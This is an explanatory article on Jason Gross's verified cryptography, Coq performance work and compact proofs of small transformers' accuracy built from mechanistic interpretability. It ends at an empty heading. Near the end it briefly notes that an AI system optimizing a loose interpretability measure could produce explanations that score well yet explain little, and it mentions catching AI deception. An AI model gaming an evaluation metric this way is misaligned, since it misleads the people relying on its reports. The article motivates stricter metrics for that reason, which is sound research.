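# Jason Gross and compact proofs: from formal verification to interpretability

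## Gross's work in software verification and the first idea of proofs about networks

Jason Gross is a computer scientist who works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or system meets a stated property on every input covered. As a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he helped write verified cryptographic code that web browsers now run, and he later joined the team that develops the Coq proof assistant. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed turning an explanation of how a neural network works into a proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy. They judged the explanation by how short the proof is and how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy.

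### Proving things about programs

A program can add up the values in an array, a row of n values in memory at positions 0 to n − 1, by keeping a counter i that starts at 0. While i is less than n, the program adds the value at position i to a running total and then raises i by one. A programmer may want to be sure that the program never reads past the end of the array, since such mistakes are a common source of security holes. Running the program on a few arrays cannot show that it avoids this mistake on every array.

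A proof can, by showing that i is at least 0 and at most n at the start of every pass through the loop. This is true at the start of the first pass, when i is 0. Suppose it is true at the start of some pass. The program reads position i only if i is less than n, so the read falls inside the array. After the program adds one, i is still at most n, so the statement is also true at the start of the next pass. By induction, it is true for every pass and for arrays of any length. If the programmer had mistakenly written "as long as i is at most n", the proof would fail at i = n, where the program would read past the end of the array.

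On 28 March 2025, Daniel Filan interviewed Gross about this kind of work and the later proofs about neural networks in episode 40 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. Gross said that finding the right statement for a loop is about the most interesting part of a proof about software. The rest is case analysis, and a 100,000-line program can have a great many cases.

People who check such proofs by hand make the same kinds of mistakes as people who write code. Verification researchers therefore use proof assistants, such as Coq (now called Rocq) or Lean, in which people write proofs that a machine checks. A large part of Coq helps the user construct a proof by searching and filling in routine steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks the result. A bug in the large part can waste the user's time, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted as long as the kernel is sound. In his doctoral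 thesis, *Performance Engineering of Proof-Based Software Systems at Scale*, Gross (2021) gives this separation as a reason to trust such systems, because a person can hope to inspect a small checker. It also separates the effort of finding a proof from the computation needed to check it, and in the later work on networks Gross counted only the computation.

### Verified cryptography

Gross's main project at MIT was Fiat Cryptography, which generates code for the arithmetic inside public-key cryptography. When a browser opens a secure (HTTPS) connection, it first agrees on a secret key with the server, and the server proves its identity with a digital signature. According to Gross's thesis adviser, Adam Chlipala, the project's code is used in these steps (*Fiat Cryptography*, 2022). The arithmetic uses numbers of several hundred bits, too big for a processor to handle at once. Programmers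 split each number over several machine words and traditionally wrote out every multiplication and carry by hand, once for each cryptographic standard and each word size.

In his thesis, Gross mentions bugs in such code that occur in as few as 19 out of 2^255 cases. He calculated that twenty years of random testing would not be enough to catch one, even with a thousand solar systems in which every atom was a computer.

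*Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, a 2019 paper by Erbsen, Philipoom, Gross and colleagues, described an alternative to relying on careful review, which had not been enough to prevent errors. In a talk on the project, Erbsen and colleagues showed an exchange about the OpenSSL library. Its source code had several "doesn't overflow" comments where the numbers could overflow, and the first fix was also wrong.

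The team wrote each algorithm once, in a general form, and proved that form correct in Coq. Their introductory example is addition. A big number is a list of digits in base 2^64, lowest digit first, and its value is the first digit plus 2^64 times the value of the rest of the list. The program "add" goes down two lists and adds the digits in pairs. The theorem is that, for all lists a and b,

value(add(a, b)) = value(a) + value(b),

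and the proof, by induction, takes a single line of Coq. The computer then specializes the general program to one case, say numbers of three digits, by carrying out in advance every step that does not depend on the digits themselves. The lists disappear and three plain additions remain. A further pass works out how large each intermediate result can get. If two inputs are each at most 2^31, their sum can reach 2^32, which just fails to fit into a 32-bit register, so the code needs a 64-bit one there. The team proved the compiler passes correct once and for all, so a new standard needs little new proof.

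In this way the team produced code for 80 different prime moduli, and Google put some of it into BoringSSL, the cryptographic library behind Chrome and Android. Erbsen and colleagues estimated that about half of the HTTPS connections browsers opened worldwide used their code. In *Scaling Correct-by-Construction Code Generation for Cryptography*, Chlipala later listed Firefox among the users. According to his *curriculum vitae*, Gross worked on the same kind of code during two internships at Google, in 2016 and 2018. VentureBeat reported his estimate that the whole project took fifteen person-years.

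### Why checking a proof becomes slow

Much of the work of verifying software comes from the length of the proofs. Gross told Filan that verified software has traditionally needed 10 to 100 lines of proof for every line of code, and his thesis gives the same range. (VentureBeat's figure is eight lines.) The obvious remedy is to have the computer generate the proofs, as Fiat Cryptography did, but then the computer's running time becomes the obstacle. Gross's thesis is about this problem.

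Gross timed Coq on code for subtracting large numbers. Coq took about 14 seconds with numbers two machine words long, just under a minute with four words, and about 20 hours with eight words, the largest size the project realistically needed. The largest test example had 17 words, and Gross extrapolated from about a hundred timings that Coq would need over four million years for it. On the curve he fitted, each extra word multiplies the time by about eleven.

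In the largest examples that Gross ran, generating the code took 14 seconds out of roughly 211 hours. Coq spent the rest of the time checking that the generated code was the same as the output of the verified generator, a comparison that looks trivial. The amount of code didn't explain the delay, since an example with n words produced only 3n lines. Gross fixed the problem with a 21-character command that changes the order in which Coq unfolds definitions when it compares two expressions. To find it, he needed a profiler, which Coq had lacked when he started, and knowledge of Coq's inner workings that wasn't in any manual.

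Filan asked whether long checking times might just reflect how complicated the programs were. Gross attributed nearly all of the slowness to the proof assistant. Checking time grew with factors unrelated to the program being verified, such as the number of hypotheses Coq was tracking. He guessed that between zero and two performance engineers had worked on Coq in about forty years. When Gross announced the thesis defence on the Coq forum, he added the informal title "Why is Coq so Slow‽ and How Do We Fix It?"

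Gross had reported more bugs in Coq than anyone else when he joined its core development team in June 2021. The performance problem remained after his thesis. *Towards a Scalable Proof Engine*, by Gross, Erbsen and colleagues, set out a research agenda for it, and Rosario returned to it in a 2025 MIT master's thesis, *Prototyping a Scalable Proof Engine*.

### Networks as programs that nobody wrote

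A neural network is also a program, but no person writes its key numbers, the weights. The network consists of layers, each of which multiplies a list of numbers by tables of weights and passes the result on. Most networks also apply a simple non-linear step between layers, such as replacing negative values with zero. During training, a computer adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The intermediate numbers that a network computes for a particular input are its activations.

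Language models and the small networks in Gross's experiments are a kind of network called a transformer. They take their input as tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens are mostly words and pieces of words in a language model, but in Gross's first experiments they were whole numbers. The network outputs a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and its answer is the token with the highest score. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which that answer is right.

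Mechanistic interpretability means studying a trained network's weights and activations to work out what algorithm it uses. Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, compared it to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, and Gross quoted the comparison in *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of seminar slides from February 2024. The comparison partly fits Gross's earlier work, which involved proving things about compiled code. But the theorem about the array program was that a certain error never happens, whereas a trained network usually does make some errors, so the natural theorem is a lower bound on its accuracy. There is also no readable version of the program to start from, and two networks with the same design and training can end up with quite different weights.

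One way to prove such a bound is to run the network on every possible input and count. This is infeasible for most networks, because each additional token multiplies the number of inputs by the size of the vocabulary. According to Gross and colleagues, most other methods established only local robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular input do not change the answer. A common technique is to push ranges of possible values through the layers, much as Fiat Cryptography did to choose its register sizes. Gross and colleagues wanted a bound that covers the whole range of inputs. They likened their approach to interactive theorem proving, where a person supplies the idea of the proof and the machine checks it. They planned to get that idea by reverse engineering the weights.

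### How the project began

Gross had been in contact with AI alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, for years before this. His repository *lob* contains a formalization of Löb's theorem that he started in June 2015 at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment organization in Berkeley. The theorem concerns formal systems strong enough to express statements about their own proofs. If such a system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explained that this 1955 theorem mattered to MIRI's research because it shows the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm has to treat its own output as part of the world, for instance when an agent modifies itself. Gross was an intern at MIRI in 2019 and joined its research staff in February 2021. His curriculum vitae describes that work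 as type theory, programming-language theory and mathematics, so it was not yet about trained networks.

Gross's move towards networks began with a write-up by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who had worked out in detail how a small network does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The seminar slides list other reasons for doing interpretability, such as catching deception by an AI system, but the "actual causal/historical reason" they give in Gross's case is that Nanda's write-up "is cool".

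The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, funded the project. In their acknowledgements, Gross and colleagues thank Christiano for the initial support and for research advice, and credit the center with making the project possible. The center's own theorists were working on heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs. Such arguments estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are independent until someone points out a connection.

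Gross led the project, devised the proof strategies and wrote up the formal proofs, working with collaborators who knew machine learning. Rajashree Agrawal, a machine-learning research engineer and co-author of the proof-engine paper, contributed to the first experiment, on a network that picks the larger of two numbers. She also developed the idea of setting the unexplained parts of a network to their most harmful values. She and Gross later founded Theorem, a company that verifies AI-written software. Thomas Kwa and Euan Ong extended the experiment to longer inputs. Lawrence Chan, who had helped develop a method for testing interpretability hypotheses, led the writing and turned informal claims into theorem statements.

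Filan suggested a kind of evidence that is easier to get than a proof. A researcher could compute a random sample of the relevant numbers inside the network and, if they all turned out small, infer that the rest probably were too. Gross thought this a good approach and was looking for someone to try it with. He said he had started with proofs because he understood them better and because the theory behind them is more settled. Mathematicians worked out long ago what counts as a proof and how to combine several proofs into one. With sampling, a researcher has to decide whether different estimates are independent, which is awkward when the same weight matrix is used in several computations. The first reason reflects Gross's training, but the second would hold for anyone. The settled theory makes proofs easier to reason about, though not easier to find.

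Proofs about networks turned out to be very hard to find, and the project's aim changed. Filan asked whether Gross wanted guarantees about networks, with interpretability as the means, or a way to measure interpretability, with proofs as the means. Gross answered that the project began with the first aim and "sort of morphed" into the second. Both aims appear on the title slide of the 2024 seminar, where the title describes the talk as "guarantees-driven" and the subtitle proposes the size of a formal proof as a metric for how detailed an understanding is. Researchers could use such a metric to decide which parts of a network need more study, long before anyone could prove anything about a model the size of GPT-4.

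The change rests on a stronger claim, which Gross also made to Filan, that nobody can get a reasonably short proof about a network without understanding the network. If he is right, a short proof is evidence of understanding even when the network is a toy and its accuracy was never in doubt.

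## The 2024 paper: proving that a small transformer finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues needed a network simple enough to explain almost completely, so that they could test whether short proofs depend on understanding. They chose a task called Max-of-K, in which a network reads K whole numbers and must output the largest. In the main experiment, K is four and the numbers run from 0 to 63. That makes 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to run the network on every one and compare each proof's guarantee with the true accuracy.

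### The two parts of a proof

Every theorem in the paper has the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b.

Here t is an input drawn at random, l is the correct answer, M(t) is the network's output and f is a score. In this experiment, f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all inputs are equally likely, so the theorem means the network's accuracy is at least b.

The proof consists of a program C and an argument Q. C computes a number from the network's weights, and Q proves that this number is a lower bound on the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Q and a record of running C on a particular network together prove the bound for that network. Q is short compared with the list of weights, so the team measured proof length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

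By the standards of Gross's earlier work, the theorems still lack a machine check of Q and a bound on rounding error. Fiat Cryptography also combined one general theorem with a computation for each case, but a machine checked its general theorem. Gross told Filan that C was written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and Q with pen and paper, though a proof assistant could have handled both. Q assumes exact real numbers, while a computer runs the network with rounded ones. The team left bounding this difference to future work and expected existing methods to be good enough.

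Very short proofs and very tight ones are both easy to write. A program that ignores the weights and returns 0 gives a valid but vacuous bound, while the brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy. Running a nearly perfect network on half of the inputs and counting the rest as errors guarantees about 50% accuracy with half the computation. An explanation is useful in a proof only if it gives a better tradeoff between length and tightness than this.

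Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation. They overwrite the parts of the network that should be unimportant if the explanation is right, for example with zeros, and check whether the network still works. A proof has to hold for the actual values of those parts, but it saves work only if C doesn't have to compute them all. Agrawal's solution, pessimal ablation, is to set the unexplained parts to their most harmful values. If the network still gives the right answer, it must also do so with the actual values.

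### What the network does

The team trained 151 copies of the network from different random starting weights. They trained each one on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. The copies' average accuracy on all inputs was 99.92%. The researchers worked out the algorithm by studying one copy, then used summary statistics to confirm that the others work the same way.

The network is a transformer whose only layer is an attention layer. It computes an attention score for each of the four positions, based on the number there and the last number in the sequence. It exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to get four weights that add up to one. Each number has its own list of 64 logits, one for every possible answer, and the network uses the weights to average the four lists. A direct path around the attention layer adds another list,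 which depends only on the last number.

In the trained copies, the attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of one in the number. Since e^1.24 is about 3.4, each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it. In the sequence 12, 50, 47, 30, the 50 gets about 41 times as much weight as the 47, and about 98% of the total. The network then copies what it attends to, because the highest logit in a number's list is usually the one for that number. Copying fails for numbers up to about 6, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, in roughly 0.01% of sequences. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and the direct path contributes little.

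Sequences are harder when the largest number is close to the others. In the sequence 49, 50, 49, 49, the 50 gets only about 53% of the weight, and whether the answer is right depends on what the three copies of 49 add to the logits. Most of the loss in the shorter proofs comes from sequences like this.

### From every sequence to three numbers

The brute-force proof takes about 2^47 operations and gives the exact average accuracy, 0.9992.

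Gross told Filan how he looked for a shorter proof. He first set a limit on computation, such as one proportional to the cube of the vocabulary size, and then asked how finely he could divide the inputs into cases without exceeding it. With a cubic limit, he could use a separate case for every combination of the largest number, the last number and one other. Both the case analysis and the attention to how much computation checking requires come from his work on software.

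Sequences can contain four different numbers, so the proof has to show that three are enough. In the sequence 20, 35, 50, 41, for example, the largest number is 50, and the wrong answer under consideration is the last number, 41. Each number n in the sequence has a weight w(n), before division by the total, and a value v(n), the amount by which its list favours 41 over 50. The attention layer favours 41 over 50 by the weighted average of these values, s, so the four terms w(n) × (v(n) − s) add up to zero.

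Now replace the 20 with a second 35. Leaving aside the small effects of position, the sum changes by

w(35) × (v(35) − s) − w(20) × (v(20) − s).

Replacing the 35 with a second 20 changes the sum by the same amount in the opposite direction, so one of the two replacements makes the network favour the wrong answer at least as much as before. If the network is right on both 35, 35, 50, 41 and 20, 20, 50, 41, it must also be right on the original sequence. The same argument works for longer inputs, with replacements repeated until all the free positions hold the same number.

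C therefore only has to examine sequences with at most three distinct numbers, which Gross and colleagues call pure sequences. It takes the worst case over their order and the effects of position, then counts the mixed sequences that the successful pure ones cover. Thomas Kwa and Euan Ong contributed substantially to this proof, which guarantees an average accuracy of 0.953 with about 2^25 operations. That guarantee is less than five percentage points below the brute-force result, and checking it takes about four million times fewer operations.

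The cubic proof also works for longer inputs. The team trained more networks on five, ten and twenty numbers, and the proof guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, in under two minutes. Twenty numbers can form about 10^36 sequences, and brute force would need about 2^148 operations, so the proof clearly beats enumeration, at least on this task. It also needs surprisingly little interpretability. According to Gross, its only insight is that the network gets its answer by attending to a single token, and the proof treats everything else as error.

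### Below the cubic budget

The next compute budget was roughly the square of the vocabulary size, too small to check every combination of three numbers separately. Since attention falls by a factor of 3.4 with each step down, a number far below the largest gets almost no weight, and its list of logits hardly matters. For each largest and last number, C can therefore treat all the numbers below some cutoff as one case and assume the worst case for them. It counts a sequence as an error if another number falls between the cutoff and the maximum. In the copy that the team studied most closely, this rule counted about 6.9% of sequences as errors.

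A search finds the best cutoffs in advance, and the simplest version of that search takes longer than the brute-force proof. The search time does not count towards proof length, because C only has to read the table of cutoffs and check that they work. Proof assistants separate finding from checking in the same way. The team also did this for matrix decompositions, counting the computation needed to check a decomposition but not to find it.

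Giving C less compute can also weaken its bound. Suppose C must find the smallest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but doesn't have enough compute to try every combination of x, y and z. It can instead minimize f and g separately and add the results, but the two minima may use different values of y. For example, let f be 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, and let g be 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1. The sum is always 10, but the separate minima are both 0, so this method gives a lower bound of 0.

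The "mean+diff" trick, as the team called it, avoids this. C averages f over x, which gives a function of y alone, and adds that average to g. The sum is 10 for both values of y. Subtracting the average from f leaves 0, so the new bound is 10 + 0, the true minimum. If f also varied with x by up to 1 in either direction, the bound would be 9. The trick works well when f depends mostly on y, and interpretability is a way to find where it does. In this network, for example, the direct path varies little with the last number. The trick raised the average bound from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation.

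Other variants save work on the table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number that the network might attend to. The table is very nearly rank one, so each entry is approximately a row factor times a column factor. The row factors are almost equal, while the column factors increase with the size of the number. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one pieces in order of size, and here the first piece is about 620 times as large as the second. C can compute the first piece exactly and put a worst-case bound on the rest. There are ten ways to bound the rest, five ways to treat the direct path, and a choice of whether to use mean+diff, which together give 100 sub-cubic strategies. Brute force and the cubic proof bring the total number of strategies to 102.

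| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without mean+diff | 0.349 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank attention | 0.675 | 2^22 | 2^12 |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | 0.610 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Cheapest treatment of attention | 0.316 | 2^21 | 2^12 |
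| Cheapest treatment of attention and direct path | 0.283 | 2^21 | 2^13 |

All the sub-cubic proofs require about the same amount of compute on a network this small. In theory, the more elaborate ones would require less than the simpler ones with a larger vocabulary and network, but here they mostly give weaker bounds.

### Whether shorter proofs use more understanding

The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, is a measure that Lawrence Chan devised. It is the number of separate values that a proof has to look up because the explanation doesn't predict them. Brute force treats the network as a black box that assigns 64 logits to each of 64^4 sequences, which makes 64^5, or 2^30, values. The cubic proof divides the network into attention, copying and the direct path, each of which is essentially a 64-by-64 table, so the total falls to about 2^14.

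Across the 102 strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter. This supports Gross's claim, but the two quantities are not independent, since a proof that looks up fewer values will usually need fewer operations. Nearly all of the drop also comes from the first step away from brute force, and the two measures are barely correlated among the sub-cubic proofs.

The team's difficulty with copying is more informative. They found no efficient way to handle it without multiplying out the matrices involved, and they also did not fully understand how those matrices produce a good copy of 64 numbers through only 32 internal dimensions. The proofs also showed that the last number has little influence through the direct path, since replacing every row of that path's table with the average row barely changed the bound. Still, Gross and colleagues acknowledged that the proofs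 led to no qualitatively new insights about the network.

The researchers also asked whether a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound when proof length stays the same. They could test this because the attention table is closer to rank one in some of the 151 copies than in others. Proofs that assume a rank-one table gave tighter bounds for the copies that fit the assumption better. In the strategy with the clearest trend, the fit explained about 41% of the variation in the bound. This test is better evidence than comparing proofs of different lengths, because it keeps the proof strategy fixed and varies only the accuracy of the explanation.

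Overall, though, the strategies that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues presented this as a puzzle in slides for the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference. The paper's answer is that people use understanding to compress a proof, and compression loses detail unless the explanation is perfect. A good explanation reduces the loss for a proof of a given length but does not remove it.

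### Small errors that add up

The attention table is the product of four matrices, and the biggest loss in the table of results comes from avoiding that multiplication. The team removed the main rank-one pieces from each matrix and found that the remaining entries, which they called structureless noise, were small and looked random. The network works because these leftovers largely cancel when the matrices are multiplied, but the team could not assume this in a proof.

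A thousand terms of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3. If the signs are unknown, the only safe bound is 10. Multiplying matrices involves many such sums, and each worst-case bound feeds into the next.

In the copy the team studied most closely, the leftover part of the full product changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by one adds about 7 to its attention score, so the leftovers cannot reverse even a one-step lead. C can compute this bound by multiplying everything out. If it multiplies only until two matrices are left and uses a worst-case bound for those, the result is 5.7, which is still below 7. If it never multiplies the leftover matrices together, the bound grows to 97, or about 14 steps. The largest number is at least 14 ahead of every different number in only about 40% of sequences, and the proofs that use this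 method guarantee an accuracy of around 0.3.

Cruder methods give no useful guarantee. One summarizes each of the four matrices by a single number, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and multiplies these numbers to get an error bound of 2,732. That is about six times the entire range of attention scores from 0 to 63, so the bound cannot establish even that the network attends more to 63 than to 0. A crude bound on the direct path's leftovers similarly reduced the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

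The noise may have some structure. When the researchers replaced the leftover entries with random values of the same typical size, the largest difference averaged about 1.31, and the real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher. They suspected that training had allowed larger errors among large numbers because a large maximum usually exceeds the second-largest number by more. But this pattern makes the noise slightly worse, and it doesn't briefly explain why the errors stay small. Gross told Filan that the team had found the main structure of the Max-of-K networks, but perhaps not the coincidences that keep the noise from growing.

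Filan asked why the proof shouldn't simply multiply the matrices. Gross agreed that this doesn't take that much computation, even in a large network. But most networks have non-linear steps between the matrices, so there is no single product to compute, and a proof has to cover all the ways those steps might interact.

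## Harder networks, and proofs as a test of explanations

The Max-of-K networks contained no multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), and Gross and colleagues left networks with MLPs to future work. Most transformers alternate MLPs with attention layers. An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Each number the function outputs is the activation of one neuron. In the next two experiments the function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

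A proof cannot multiply the two matrices together in advance, because the ReLU of a sum can differ from the sum of the ReLUs. For example, ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, while ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3. A chain of k matrices, each m by m, can be multiplied into a single matrix of m² numbers, but with ReLUs in between, all km² numbers can matter. Gross told Filan that the non-linear steps seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress, so interpretability researchers should concentrate on them.

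### Addition as numerical integration

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers modulo 59, keeping only the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Their network has one layer and 512 neurons, with attention fixed to weight the two numbers equally. It gets all 3,481 possible pairs right. Earlier researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but they had checked that description by running the MLP on every pair.

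The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, at an angle of k × a. The frequency k is a whole number of 59ths of a full turn, so 59 lands on the same point as 0. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point at half the angle for a + b, or directly opposite that. The MLP then has to double this angle, which also removes the ambiguity, since half a turn becomes a full turn. The network the team studied most closely does this on four circles at once, with k equal to 12, 18, 21 and 22 fifty-ninths of a turn.

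Yip and colleagues found out how the MLP doubles the angle. Almost every neuron works mainly with one frequency and has its own phase φ, a fixed offset on the circle. Leaving aside a scale factor that all neurons on a circle share, the neuron computes ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)]. It then adds this to the logit of each possible answer c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φ). The phase on the output side is almost exactly twice the phase on the input side, and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The sum over the neurons therefore approximates an integral over all phases:

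∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron acts as one rectangle under the curve. The rectangle's height is the curve's value at the neuron's phase, and its width depends on the neuron's weights.

Substituting a new variable θ for φ + k(a+b)/2 shows why the identity holds. The function repeats after a full turn, so this shift doesn't change the integral. The numbers a, b and c then appear only in the factor cos(k(a + b − c)), which multiplies the integral of ReLU(cos θ) · cos 2θ. That integral is 2/3. Gross told Filan that this symmetry accounts for most of the explanation. The only other fact needed about the non-linear step is that the remaining integral is positive.

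The proof bounds the difference between the sum of rectangles and the integral, so its theorem gives an upper limit on the MLP's error, whereas the Max-of-K theorems gave lower limits on accuracy. Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2, and applied the error bound to |x|/2 because x/2 is linear and easy to compress separately. The curve for the |x|/2 part is never steeper than 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase it differs from the top of the rectangle by at most 2d. Adding up these differences, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double, takes one pass over the neurons, and the resulting bound holds for every a, b and c.

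This bounds the relative error at between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the frequency. A bound of 1 or more would be vacuous, because the error could then be as large as the integral. The team computed the actual error by brute force and found it was between 0.03 and 0.05. Among 151 networks, 100 had neurons whose main input and output frequencies all matched. Where the integral described these networks well, the explanation gave a median bound of 0.40, about half the 0.85 from a naive method.

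The bound is still more than ten times the actual error because the proof assumes that every rectangle is wrong in the worst direction. In the real network, rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and these errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues found no efficient way to account for this. Gross told Filan that they know which points on the curve the network uses, but not why those points approximate the integral so well. He added that whenever he got stuck compressing a proof, he found that he had not understood that part of the network.

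The study also explained a puzzle about how these networks handle inputs a and b that lie on nearly opposite sides of a circle. The average of a and b is then close to the centre, so the logits for all answers should be nearly equal. But a formula with this weakness explains only 86% of the variation in the real logits, while one without it explains 98%. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which favours the right answer in just those cases. The Max-of-K proofs had produced no such insight, although the clue here was the first formula's poor fit rather than a weak bound.

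### Composing permutations

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (earlier titled *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. The network receives two of these rearrangements, or permutations, and has to output the combined one. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) had given different accounts of how such networks do this.

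According to Wu and colleagues' new explanation, the network represents a permutation of five objects by how it moves a four-dimensional shape with five evenly spaced corners. The equivalent shape for four objects is a regular tetrahedron, and every rearrangement of its corners is a rotation or reflection. The neurons correspond to ordered pairs of corners, so a complete set for the five-cornered shape covers 25 pairs. A permutation only rearranges the corners, which changes the order of the 25 terms but not their total. A network that follows this scheme exactly therefore scores the right answer above the others by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs.

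The proof starts by constructing such an exact network, the idealised model, from the real network's weights and the explanation. It then computes the idealised model's margin, which is the right answer's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. Because of the symmetry, running the idealised model once is enough. For each input, the proof then bounds how much the differences between the two networks could reduce this margin. If the margin is 5 and the differences can reduce it by at most 3, the right answer must still have the highest logit in the real network. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs for which the margin is larger than the bound.

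Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks from different random starting weights. On average, the proof took 0.75 seconds to check, compared with 2.20 seconds for the brute-force proof. The gap should widen for larger sets of permutations, because the computation required grows with the square of the number of permutations for the proof and with the cube for brute force.

The average bound was 50.4%, with almost perfect accuracy guaranteed for about half of the networks and nothing for most of the rest. The researchers examined the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of corners, while others did not use the same reference direction for all pairs, which breaks the symmetry argument. The average bound was 91.7% for the 55% of networks with neither defect. Since 55% of 91.7 is 50.4, the other networks contributed practically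 nothing to the overall average. The researchers identified the defects only after the proof had failed, which makes the 91.7% look somewhat better than a prediction made in advance would. But the defects are visible in the weights, and the researchers had not known about them before.

Wu and colleagues also wrote a proof based on the explanation by Stander and colleagues, which uses cosets. One coset, for example, is the set of all permutations that move the first object to the third place. In that explanation, each neuron responds nearly the same way to all permutations in a coset, so a proof could check one member and skip the others. But the explanation doesn't specify how strongly the neuron responds to different cosets, so the proof has to use the worst case. The idealised model still had a positive margin, but the possible differences from the real network were much larger than this,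 so the bound was vacuous for all 100 networks.

In all these proofs, nearly all the computation goes into bounding the difference between the explanation and the real network. Filan, who had supervised Wu's research, remembered this part as incredibly tedious. Gross agreed that it was fiddly, but said that the tricks for bounding matrix products, which he had thought might be specific to Max-of-K, also worked for modular addition and permutations.

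### What a bound says about an explanation

The checking program returns a valid bound whatever explanation it receives, so a wrong explanation can only weaken that bound. A tight bound that takes much less computation than brute force is therefore strong evidence that the explanation captures how the network works.

A vacuous bound is much weaker evidence against an explanation. The explanation may be wrong or incomplete, but the person who turned it into a proof may also have made worst-case assumptions that were harsher than necessary. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that this could have happened with the coset proof, because there is no formal rule for translating an explanation into a proof. The coset explanation also contains a good deal of truth. All the networks they examined had the coset pattern, and their own explanation accounts for that pattern.

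Experiments that alter a network's activations have the opposite strengths. They can show that an explanation is wrong, but results consistent with an explanation are weaker evidence that it is right. Stander and colleagues ran such experiments and got results consistent with the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that explanation could not be right, and the results still pointed toward cosets.

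Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan helped develop before this project, is a systematic test of this kind. A researcher states which parts of the network produce a behaviour and randomizes everything that should not matter. If the behaviour survives, the explanation is faithful to the network. Gross objected in the interview with Filan that the whole network counts as a perfect explanation of itself, since there is nothing left to randomize. Counting the parts of an explanation doesn't solve this, because a single part could contain the entire computation.

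Filan suggested measuring how far the explanation can be compressed, as with a zip file. Gross replied that if a network finds the largest number perfectly, "it computes max" is a very short and accurate description. That description leaves out how the network does it, whereas a proof has to establish from the network's particular weights that it computes the maximum. Proof length therefore measures how much an explanation shortens the work of running the network on all the data, rather than how small a file the network fits into.

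Gross nevertheless thinks highly of causal scrubbing and expects a probabilistic version of compact proofs to look a lot like it. Proofs are even more demanding, because they also have to rule out everything that could have gone wrong. He compared this to explaining how a person grows. A full explanation would describe the growth processes and also show that nothing in the body acts like a poison that would stop them. Interpretability researchers rarely attempt the second task. Gross said existing work in the field looks "horrible" by the standard of compact proofs, but he thought it was doing decently at its more usual aim of discovering meaningful structure.

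A measure this strict is most useful when machines produce the explanations. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to label the neurons of an older model, and Gross found it hard to say how much to trust the labels. An AI system optimizing for a loose measure may find explanations that score well and explain little, but it cannot fake a short proof of a tight bound. Slides from a talk by Gross's team, the Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), list formal guarantees, optimization and automation among the reasons for wanting a metric.

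*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) used criteria from the philosophy of science to compare compact proofs with three other approaches to interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi considered compact proofs promising because the method directly rewards accuracy and simplicity, and because getting a useful bound generally requires explaining the network's actual mechanism. They also noted that nobody knew how to get such bounds for much larger models. Their assessment used a scoring rubric and no new experiments, and it was not independent, since Jaburi had co-authored the permutation study.

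### From crosscoders to proofs

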